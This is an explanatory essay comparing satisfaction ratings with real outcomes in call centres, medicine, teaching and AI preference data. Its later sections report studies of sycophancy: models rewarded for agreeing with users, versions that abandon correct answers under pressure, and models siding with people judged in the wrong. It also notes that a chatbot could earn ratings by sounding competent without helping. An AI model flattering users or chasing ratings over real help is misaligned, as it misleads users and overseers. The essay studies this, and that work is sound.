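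Solving talk made passengers more satisfied, especially later in the exchange. When the employee used an average amount of relational talk, the estimated effect of solving talk grew from 0.11 at the start, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.64 at the end. The effect at the end was 1.54 when she used little relational talk. It disappeared when she used a lot, so passengers apparently gave an employee who kept apologising little credit for her work on the problem.

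Television is an odd source of data. The producers told the researchers that they hadn't scripted or steered anything, but editors cut each exchange from at least half an hour of filming to ten minutes or less. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 568 people who had recently flown listened to a conversation about a lost bag or a missed flight. The customer got the same result in every version.

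| | Effect of more solving talk, with little relational talk | Effect of more solving talk, with much relational talk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost bag | +0.78 | +0.21 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Missed flight | +0.94 | +0.44 |

More relational talk had no detectable effect on satisfaction when the employee did little to solve the problem, and it lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 when she did a lot. Computer-generated voices spoke both parts, which probably made the sympathy less convincing. The employee also used the same number of words in every version, so any extra sympathy replaced something else she could have said.

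The example of systems A and B assumed that a warm tone makes ratings less sensitive to help, and this experiment found something similar. The example also assumed that warmth raises ratings whether or not the system solves the case, but in the experiment warmth raised them in neither condition. Solving talk, however, raised satisfaction even though the customer's result never changed. Customers may reasonably value an employee who explains the options and makes an effort, but their approval doesn't prove that the effort worked. An agent or a chatbot could earn better ratings by sounding busy and competent, just as it could by sounding kind.

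In both sets of experiments, warm talk did little good in the middle of a conversation, when the employee should be dealing with the problem. At the end, Packard and colleagues found that warmth helps, while Marinova and colleagues found that it gets in the way. Urgency may explain the difference, since someone who has just arranged to return a pair of trousers can enjoy a friendly goodbye more easily than someone whose plane is about to leave.

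In *Inside the call*, Peasley, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to analyse more than 28,000 incoming calls. They concluded that neither a relational nor a task-focused approach works for every call, and that agents need to adapt to the kind of call. Subtracting a fixed number of points from satisfaction scores to correct for friendliness may therefore be a mistake, because the right number for a call about trousers may be wrong for a call about a missed flight.

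Whether warmth or competence matters more also depends on what the survey asks. *Disentangling the Differential Roles of Warmth and Competence Judgments* (Güntürkün, Haumann and Mikolon, 2020) reports a field study and two experiments with more than 3,700 people in total, covering services from doctors and hairdressers to car repair and banking. Customers who saw a provider as warm were more likely to feel attached to the company and identify with it, and warmth affected these feelings more than competence did. Competence mattered more for customers' willingness to buy and the share of their spending they gave the provider. The researchers place satisfaction somewhere between these two groups of outcomes.

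A company can therefore change how much warmth affects its satisfaction scores by choosing what to ask customers. Friendly agents will score better on questions about attachment, while agents who seem capable, whether or not they are, will score better on questions about future purchases.

### When ratings and resolution part ways

Two large studies of AI tools for human agents measured several of these outcomes at once. In both, the AI suggested replies and the agent decided whether to use them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents for a business software company as it gradually introduced a tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, mostly because they finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose only slightly.

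Customers also became more polite in their messages and less likely to ask for a supervisor. The study tracked the Net Promoter Score too, but *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its average effect on service quality as null. This suggests that politeness is not a good guide to ratings, perhaps because a nicer chat does little to change a customer's opinion of the software. A manager who looked only at the tone of customers' messages would have had a more favourable view of the tool than one who looked only at the score.

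Ni and colleagues found the opposite pattern at Alibaba, where ratings improved but resolution didn't. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats about returns, refunds and similar problems on the shopping site Taobao, and customers rated roughly 15 percent of them from 1 to 5. The researchers measured resolution by whether the customer came back with the same issue within three days.

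Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points, from 3.46, and cut the share of ratings that were a 1 or a 2 by 1.2 percentage points. Agents ignored most of the suggestions, so the researchers also estimated the effect of using them. Using the assistant in every chat, rather than never, would raise the rating by about 0.18 points. By either method, the effect on repeat contact was close to zero and not statistically significant, even though there was plenty of room for improvement, with 38 percent of customers coming back within three days.

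The assistant had no detectable effect on how many customers left a rating, so a change in who responded is unlikely to explain the result. Ni and colleagues point instead to Alibaba's rules. The assistant could help an agent understand a refund request and write a better reply, but the agent still couldn't approve a refund that the rules didn't allow. Customers had a smoother conversation, but their problem often went unsolved.

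The study tested more than tone. Agents with the assistant replied faster and did more of the talking, and customers had to write less and upload fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues count these as real benefits, and a customer can reasonably give an extra point for a quicker chat. But Alibaba would be wrong to conclude from the higher ratings that agents were solving more problems.

The results also differed greatly between agents. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points, with no significant change in repeat contact. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contact rose by 0.9 percentage points, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Luck may explain part of this pattern. Agents whose earlier ratings were low or high partly by chance would tend to move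 back toward the average anyway, and the comparison with other agents may not fully remove this effect.

If the figures are roughly right, ratings correctly indicated a problem with Alibaba's best agents, whose customers were less happy and came back more often. Ratings for its lowest-rated agents improved hugely, but their customers kept coming back about as often as before.

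## Do ratings follow results in medicine and teaching?

Call centres have no good measure of whether an agent solved a problem, but hospitals and universities have medical records, death certificates and exam papers, which don't depend on patients' or students' opinions. Researchers in both fields have compared ratings with such results, and they disagree about what they found.

### Patients' ratings and their medical records

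Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, studied 236 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health. Over 13 months, they checked each patient's care against 207 indicators of good care for 22 conditions, such as pneumonia and heart disease. The patients then rated their care on a 10-point scale. According to RAND (2006), where several of the team worked, the average rating was 9, although the patients had received only 55 percent of the recommended care.

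In a study of 236 patients, those who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, while the technical quality of their care had no statistically significant effect. But with a sample of that size, and most patients very pleased, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The link with communication may also partly reflect how generously each patient answers questions, since the patients supplied both scores. Good communication also includes explaining things clearly, so it is not the same as warmth.

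Patients elsewhere also seem to be poor judges of technical quality. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* reports a correlation of −0.10 between clients' opinions of clinics in Ghana and the clinics' technical quality. The correlation for staff opinions was 0.46.

A much larger body of research seems to give more support to a link between ratings and results. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety*, summarised 55 studies and concluded that patients with better experiences consistently had safer and more effective care. They counted 429 positive associations and 127 cases of no association. However, they didn't compare how strong the associations were, and journals may be more willing to publish positive ones. The evidence on technical quality was mixed.

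*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023, found a less consistent pattern for safety. Seven studies found a consistent positive association between patient experience and safety, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients had worse experiences where care was safer. The team works for a charity that sells patient surveys, which makes its mixed result more believable.

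Some of the clearest links in that review involve things a patient would notice. Wards with fewer falls had more satisfied patients, and patients who suffered harm in hospital rated their doctors and nurses lower. A patient is much less likely to notice that her doctor skipped a recommended test. Ratings may therefore follow results that patients can see but not those that appear only in medical records.

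### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

The most alarming result comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. Four of the five satisfaction questions asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient, and the fifth asked for an overall rating of care. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

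In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 8.8 percent higher health spending and 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission. The researchers could track deaths among 36,428 people, for an average of 3.9 years, and in that group the most satisfied had a 26 percent higher risk of dying. That estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 53 percent.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may keep patients happy by granting requests for unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. That harm would come from agreeing to the requests rather than from being warm. A doctor can refuse a scan kindly, and the researchers cite evidence that patients can stay satisfied after a refusal if the doctor takes their concerns seriously. But this takes longer, and a busy doctor may find it easier to order the scan.

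But the study didn't assign patients to pleasing or strict doctors, so the satisfied patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their risk of dying. This confounding can make satisfaction look either protective or harmful. For example, a study might include 1,000 healthy patients, 2 percent of whom will die, and 1,000 sick patients, 10 percent of whom will die, all receiving identical care.

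| Who is satisfied | Deaths among satisfied patients | Deaths among dissatisfied patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the healthy, 40% of the sick | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 40% of the healthy, 70% of the sick | 7.1% | 4.7% |

In the first row, people who feel well are pleased with everything, including their doctors, so satisfaction seems to lower the risk of death. In the second, sick people see their doctors often, come to depend on them and are pleased with them, so satisfaction seems to raise that risk. Comparing healthy patients with healthy patients, and sick with sick, would remove the difference in both rows, but only if researchers know who is really sick.

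In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues from the same group repeated the study with more people, counting deaths among 92,952 patients during the two years each spent in the survey. When they adjusted only for factors such as age, sex, income and insurance, satisfaction had no detectable link with mortality. When they also adjusted for patients' own reports of their health, the odds of dying were 57 percent higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied. The link appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted, so it may be a fluke.

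Jerant and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out the explanation in the second row of the table. If satisfied patients were dying because they were sicker, adjusting for health should have weakened the link, but the link appeared only after the adjustment. This is a good argument, but it relies on patients' descriptions of their own health. Suppose two women both call their health "good", but one tends to rate things generously, including her doctor. Her real health is probably a little worse than the other woman's, because a stricter rater in her condition would have said "fair". Among people who report the same health, the satisfied ones would then die sooner even if their doctors were no different. Adjusting for chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital stays didn't weaken the link either, which is some evidence against generous rating as the explanation.

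Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the earlier survey data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They found a significant link between better experiences and mortality for all deaths together and for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not for deaths it might have prevented. This is evidence against the idea that satisfied patients died of bad care. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient had a significant link with mortality, perhaps because doctors spend longer with people who are seriously ill. More than half the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so one year's rating is a poor guide to the care someone received before dying several years later.

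In comparisons between hospitals, however, higher ratings go with better results. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?*, Harvard researchers found lower mortality and fewer readmissions at hospitals with higher patient scores. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid $2,698 less on average for major surgery at highly rated hospitals. As with the airline's call-centre agents, averaging many ratings removes some noise. But callers reached those agents more or less at random, while patients and their doctors choose hospitals. A rich hospital with plenty of nurses may be both pleasant and safe without either causing the other.

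There is little reason to think that satisfying patients raises their risk of death, and some reason to think that highly rated hospitals are better. But a clinic that wants to know whether its doctors follow the guidelines still has to read the records.

### Students' ratings and their exams

Students usually rate a course in its last few weeks, before they get their final grades, so they, like the customer with the double charge, have to guess part of the result.

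Researchers often test these guesses in a large course whose sections have different teachers but the same final exam. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, the sections with the highest ratings should also have the highest exam scores. A well-known 1981 review found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores, and universities have relied on it ever since.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found a much weaker relationship:

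| Studies included | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.08 |

The correction matters because many of the studies had fewer than ten sections. With eight sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to reach statistical significance, compared with about 0.21 for 85 sections. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be the ones that found a large correlation, by luck or otherwise. The largest study, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

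Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. That is slightly too strong, because their uncorrected estimate of the correlation in the 34 better-controlled studies could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.32, and different corrections produce different results. Still, a university can't expect students to learn much more if it promotes the teacher with the higher rating.

One reason may be that students misjudge how much they are learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, randomly assigned physics students to hear a lecture or to work through the same material actively. The active students learned more but felt that they had learned less. Students may mistake the effort of working through a problem for a sign that the lesson is going badly. The experiment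 changed the teaching method, so it doesn't show what effect a warmer lecturer would have, but it does show that people can misjudge which method helped them more.

### What happened in the next course

The exam itself may be a poor measure of learning, since a teacher can drill students on its questions. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, were able to check this at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses, so popular professors can't attract better students. All sections of the introductory calculus course share a syllabus and an exam. Each professor marks one question for the whole course, so none can please their own students by marking them leniently. All students must then take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, even if they disliked calculus.

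The researchers estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' scores in calculus and in the later courses. They compared the professors' ranks on these two measures with their ranks on a question about how effectively they had helped students learn. The ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with results in the later courses. The professor who ranked last for results in the later courses ranked sixth for student ratings and seventh for calculus results.

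Professors with more experience and higher academic rank tended to have students who did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced professors may teach closely to the exam, which all professors see in advance, while more experienced ones spend time on ideas that become useful later.

The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in the later courses. The conflict between good early and good later results is also less certain than the correlation of −0.68 between professors' ranks on the two suggests. The study's more direct estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In an earlier version covering all the subjects studied, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors"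 of later results, a milder conclusion than the negative one for calculus. It is safer to conclude that good ratings failed to identify the professors who helped students in the long run than that good ratings are a bad sign.

Even that conclusion depended on random assignment and on results from later courses. If students had chosen their professors, weak later results might mean only that popular professors attract weaker students, just as high mortality among satisfied patients might mean only that they were sicker. Without the later courses, the Academy would have seen the correlation of 0.36 and reasonably decided that its ratings worked.

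Randomly assigning students to professors can't show which of a professor's habits earned the ratings or affected the later results, because students experience all of those habits together. To learn what warmth does, a researcher would have to vary it separately, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their warm and cold instructor, and also measure what students know months later. An A/B test of two chatbots that differ only in tone could easily vary warmth separately. But a test that ends after seven days, as Meta's did, could miss later effects, much as the Academy would have if it had stopped at the calculus exam.

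## What do people's choices between AI answers reward?

Preference data rarely isolate warmth, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in many ways. The friendlier answer may also be longer, better laid out and more accurate, and the person who prefers it doesn't have to say why. With thousands of such choices, analysts can still estimate how much each difference counted. In most of these estimates, people favour longer answers, but warmth seems to matter a good deal in some datasets and hardly at all in others.

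### From choices to weights

The usual method has three steps:

1. A person, a program or a language model labels every answer for features such as length, friendliness and correctness.
2. The analyst subtracts one answer's features from the other's. Anything the two share cancels out.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The regression uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of feature differences, d, in place of the difference between two rewards:

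d = b₁ × (difference in feature 1) + b₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Suppose that in invented data on billing questions, each point on a friendliness scale has a weight of 0.3 and being correct has a weight of 0.8. If two answers are alike except that one is a point friendlier, d is 0.3 and the friendlier answer wins 57 percent of the time. If they differ only in correctness, the correct one wins 69 percent of the time. If one answer is a point friendlier but wrong and the other is correct, d is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the friendlier answer wins 38 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent if it were wrong and no friendlier.

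Such weights depend heavily on which features the analyst includes. If friendly answers tend to be longer and the analyst leaves out length, the weight on friendliness includes some of the effect of length. But including length can hide part of the effect of friendliness, since it takes extra words to be kind.

### Agreement and assertiveness

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study agreement. It described pairs of answers by 23 features, using data from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between replies from models made by the AI company Anthropic. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. People also favoured truthful answers. Training a model on these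 choices therefore rewards both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so it matters which kind of agreement people reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from different models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gaps also varied with the user's claim:

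| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That conclusion seems fair for Community Alignment and partly fair for HH-RLHF. It is harder to accept for Arena, where the preference for agreeable answers was larger when the user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. The gaps are also not adjusted for tone or length, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were kinder.

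A confident tone can also mislead people about content. Chen and colleagues report that Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human feedback is not gold standard*, found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Assertiveness is part of tone but has little to do with warmth, since a curt answer can sound certain too. A chatbot can sound certain that the customer's second charge has been cancelled even when it has no information about that charge.

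### Friendliness in three datasets

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured friendliness directly, as one of 40 traits. They gave pairs of answers to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each trait, the model picked the answer that showed more of it or reported no relevant difference. The researchers then checked how often people had preferred the answer the model picked.

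They did this for three datasets. The first was 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. In the second, MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged new answers to prompts from older datasets. The third, PRISM, has about 8,000 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects.

The team reports its results as kappa, a score from −1 to 1 on which 0 means that the trait and people's choices match no more often than chance. In the version they use, (kappa + 1) / 2 gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer with more of the trait. Friendliness in MultiPref has a kappa of 0.42, for example, so the friendlier answer won 71 percent of the time. The same conversion gives these win rates:

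| Answer judged to be… | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier | 71% | 53% | 61.5% |
| More polite | 70.5% | 50.5% | 63% |
| More enthusiastic | 73% | 58.5% | 56% |
| More confident | 64.5% | 61.5% | 61% |
| More in agreement with the user | 52% | 65.5% | 56% |
| More verbose | 67.5% | 58% | 63.5% |
| More factually correct | 75.5% | 67.5% | 75.5% |

Each rate covers only the pairs in which the model saw a difference. For friendliness this was 30 percent of pairs in MultiPref, 36 percent in Arena and 41 percent in PRISM. To allow for this, Findeis and colleagues multiply kappa by the share of relevant pairs and call the result "strength":

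| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Verbosity has much greater strength than the other traits because one answer is almost always wordier than the other. A trait that rarely differs between answers can have little strength even if people care about it a lot.

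The win rates suggest that people can reward warmth without rewarding agreement, and the reverse, so an analyst who treated the two as a single trait would miss the difference. MultiPref's annotators strongly favoured friendlier answers but were nearly indifferent to agreement. Arena's voters favoured agreement but were nearly indifferent to friendliness. In Arena's few relevant pairs, voters preferred the answer that agreed with a user's factual error 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent in MultiPref.

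Correctness ranks first among the seven traits in the table of win rates in all three datasets, but a language model judged which answer was more correct. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers themselves, the model's choice matched theirs only 64 percent of the time. The analysis also considers each trait separately, so a friendlier answer may have won because it was longer or better.

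A fixed list of traits can leave out ones that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a large set of features from the data and describes each text with a few of them. Researchers can often name each feature. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators actually express. For instance, if both answers in every pair are equally warm, no analysis of the dataset can show whether people like warmth.

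Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what was predictable about people's choices. Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. Findeis and colleagues likewise found that refusals won only 12.5 percent of the relevant Arena pairs. So although Arena voters are hard to win over with a friendly tone, their votes can still penalise an answer that was right to refuse.

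### What people say matters and what their ratings reward

Before rating anything, PRISM's participants also scored how important different qualities of an answer were to them, from 0 to 100. The averages were 89.6 for being helpful and relevant, 88.7 for being factual and informative, and 54.2 for reflecting their own values. The survey had no question about friendliness, so it can't show whether people underestimate how much a friendly tone affects them.

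Participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Chen and colleagues used software to measure twelve features of each answer. They estimated how the rating changed with each feature, holding constant the other features, the conversation, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.14. Positive sentiment added only 0.19 points, and phrases such as "great question" or "I completely understand" added 0.09.

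The researchers also tested whether people who cared more about a quality rewarded it more. They first used simple measures of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority put only 0.09 points more weight on the matching measure, which is indistinguishable from zero. But most of these measures had little to do with what participants perceived. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer, the figure rose to 0.93. For example, people who said they valued well-written, coherent answers tended to give higher ratings to models that others thought wrote well and coherently.

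People's stated priorities mean something, but they reveal little about which visible features affect their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson's students were similarly unaware that a teacher's warmth had changed their opinion of his looks. Specific requests were more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A company that wants to know how tone affects its ratings should probably ask users whether they want fewer compliments or apologies, rather than whether they value helpfulness, and then check their answers against their ratings.

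Even knowing what people had asked for did little to help predict their choices. The basic model, which treated everyone alike, put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order. Adding each person's requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11.

### A study that found almost nothing

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found even less sign that tone matters. In HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 pairs, being the preferred answer had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. An emotion classifier found slightly more joy and love in the preferred answers and slightly more anger in the rejected ones, but the two sets looked very similar.

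Correlations this small seem to rule out any real preference for a warm tone, but they don't, because sentiment also varies enormously between conversations. A conversation about a burglary will sound negative whichever reply a person prefers. Suppose the two texts in each pair differ by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and people choose the more positive one 60 percent of the time. The chosen texts will then score higher by an average of only 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04. Scores in HH-RLHF cluster near both ends of the scale, so their standard deviation could be about 0.9. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, the correlation is half the average difference divided by the standard deviation:

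0.02 / 0.9 = 0.022

A 60 percent win rate for positive answers could therefore produce a correlation about as small as the one Oprea and Bâra found. Comparing the two answers within each pair would avoid the problem, but Oprea and Bâra seem to have calculated their correlation across all the texts together.

The study probably also measured the conversations leading up to the replies, which would make the chosen and rejected replies look more alike than they were. HH-RLHF stores each reply with the conversation before it, and both replies in a pair share that conversation. The texts averaged about 950 characters, and the study counted refusals in 72 to 73 percent of both the chosen and the rejected texts. Those figures are surprisingly high for single replies.

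Another difficulty appears in one of the paper's examples, where a user writes that he feels much better when he gets drunk. The rejected reply begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake". The preferred reply suggests that he drinks to calm down when stressed, and recommends deep breaths instead. Software that counts cheerful words would probably favour the first reply, but many people would find the second more caring. The first also comes closer to approving of his drinking, so the annotator may have rejected it for that reason and not for its tone.

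### Dataset, measure or task?

Two better-designed analyses also found little effect of tone, so the study's problems don't justify dismissing its result. Friendlier and more polite answers had almost no advantage in Arena, and Chen and colleagues found that positive sentiment had almost no weight in PRISM, even when comparing answers to the same prompt.

The friendlier answer's win rate ranged from 53 to 71 percent depending on the dataset, even though Findeis and colleagues used the same model and list of traits throughout. The model detected a difference in friendliness slightly more often in Arena than in MultiPref, so Arena's voters had plenty of chances to reward friendliness, and a lack of such differences doesn't explain the variation.

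The measure of tone matters as well. Two teams analysed ratings from the same PRISM participants. One found that friendlier answers won 61.5 percent of the time, and the other found that positive sentiment was associated with a rating a fifth of a point higher. A language model can recognise "I'm sorry, paying twice is a real nuisance" as friendly, but software that counts positive and negative words may well score it as negative. Chen and colleagues also held constant the length of the answer and the chatbot that wrote it. If some chatbots are friendly in nearly every reply, holding the chatbot constant removes much of the advantage they get from friendliness. Neither team tried the other's measure of tone, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the measure and how much from the adjustments.

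Language models are not reliable judges of tone either. Findeis and colleagues had two models compare the politeness of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. A Gemini model clearly rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite (strength 0.47), while a Claude model rated GPT-4o as more polite (−0.22). The two researchers who labelled pairs by hand barely agreed beyond chance about which pairs differed in politeness.

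The type of task can't fully explain why the preference for friendliness varies between datasets. Warmth ought to count for more in a talk about grief than in a request for code. Formatting distinguished the answers in 71 percent of Arena pairs but only 20 percent of PRISM pairs, which suggests that Arena has more technical requests. But MultiPref falls between them on formatting and has the largest preference for friendliness.

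How much people reward friendliness may depend on whether the question is their own. Arena's visitors ask their own questions and can often tell whether the answer helps them. MultiPref's annotators judge answers to other people's prompts, much as Packard and colleagues' participants read about other people's shipping problems, and may pay more attention to manner because they have no problem of their own to solve. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, but as crowdworkers in a study, and their preference for friendliness falls between Arena's and MultiPref's. This explanation is a guess based on three datasets that also differ in their models, dates and instructions. Expertise seems to matter little. MultiPref's experts and non-experts had similar preferences overall, and friendliness was not among the five traits on which its groups of annotators differed most.

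A small weight on warmth could still cause problems, because developers can change tone far more than it varies in these datasets. In spring 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared it with the public release, and their figures imply that the experimental version was more enthusiastic in at least 95 percent of pairs. In the invented billing data, one extra point of friendliness gives a wrong answer a 38 percent chance of beating a correct one. With three extra points, that chance rises to 52 percent, provided people don't start to find the friendliness cloying.

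## Do people rate an AI higher when it pleases them but helps no better?

Analysts of preference data can't control how the answers differ. In an experiment, researchers can make a chatbot more or less pleasing, randomly assign users to a version, and look for signs of help that don't depend on users' ratings. Four recent research projects did roughly this. In three, people rated the more pleasing chatbot higher. In the fourth, they rated it about as highly as one that helped them far more. But the pleasing chatbots mostly pleased people by agreeing with them, and only some of this evidence is about tone.

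### A chatbot that stands its ground

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The "objective" version had to judge users' claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed only very gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version agreed even when that made it less accurate. The baseline got no special instructions.

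The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, the model answered a question, and then a simulated user who supported a wrong answer repeatedly challenged it. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7 percent. On exam questions without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53 and 54 percent, so they had similar knowledge but differed in how easily pressure changed their answers.

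Then 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy proposals: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

| Version | Replies that validated the user | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 81.9% | – |
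| Baseline | 78% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The first two columns of figures come from the automated tests, and the last comes from the discussions, after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted satisfaction averages were 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. People also trusted the objective version less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26) and found it the least respectful of the four versions, although it was instructed to be respectful.

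The two sycophantic versions were not rated higher than the baseline. Their adjusted satisfaction was 0.17 and 0.12 points lower, but differences that small could easily be chance. One likely reason is that the baseline was already sycophantic. In a two-option test, it matched the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, while a neutral model would match it half the time. The baseline's average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the experiment would probably have missed a true gain smaller than about 0.4 points, judging by its margins of error.

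Kadambi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with warmth, which had most of its effect between the minimal and medium levels. A company may gain little in ratings by making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable, but it can expect to lose some by making it less agreeable. A manager who compared the baseline and hard-sycophantic versions on satisfaction alone would also see no reason to prefer either, even though the hard-sycophantic version abandons nearly every right answer under pressure.

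When people discussed their opinions with the AI, they liked the objective version least, although a separate test found it the most likely to stick to a correct answer. They weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones, because questions of opinion, such as whether to adopt a four-day week, have no correct answer to look up. They may have disliked the objective version partly because it made some of them less sure of their views. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with that version, compared with 3.6 percent for the baseline. That doubt was probably unpleasant, though some of it may have been useful.

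### Advice about quarrels

Approval and good advice are more likely to conflict when someone asks whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask this question. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of these cases.

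The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes and read an AI-written reply that either took their side or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. The estimated effects of taking the person's side, on seven-point scales, were:

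| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

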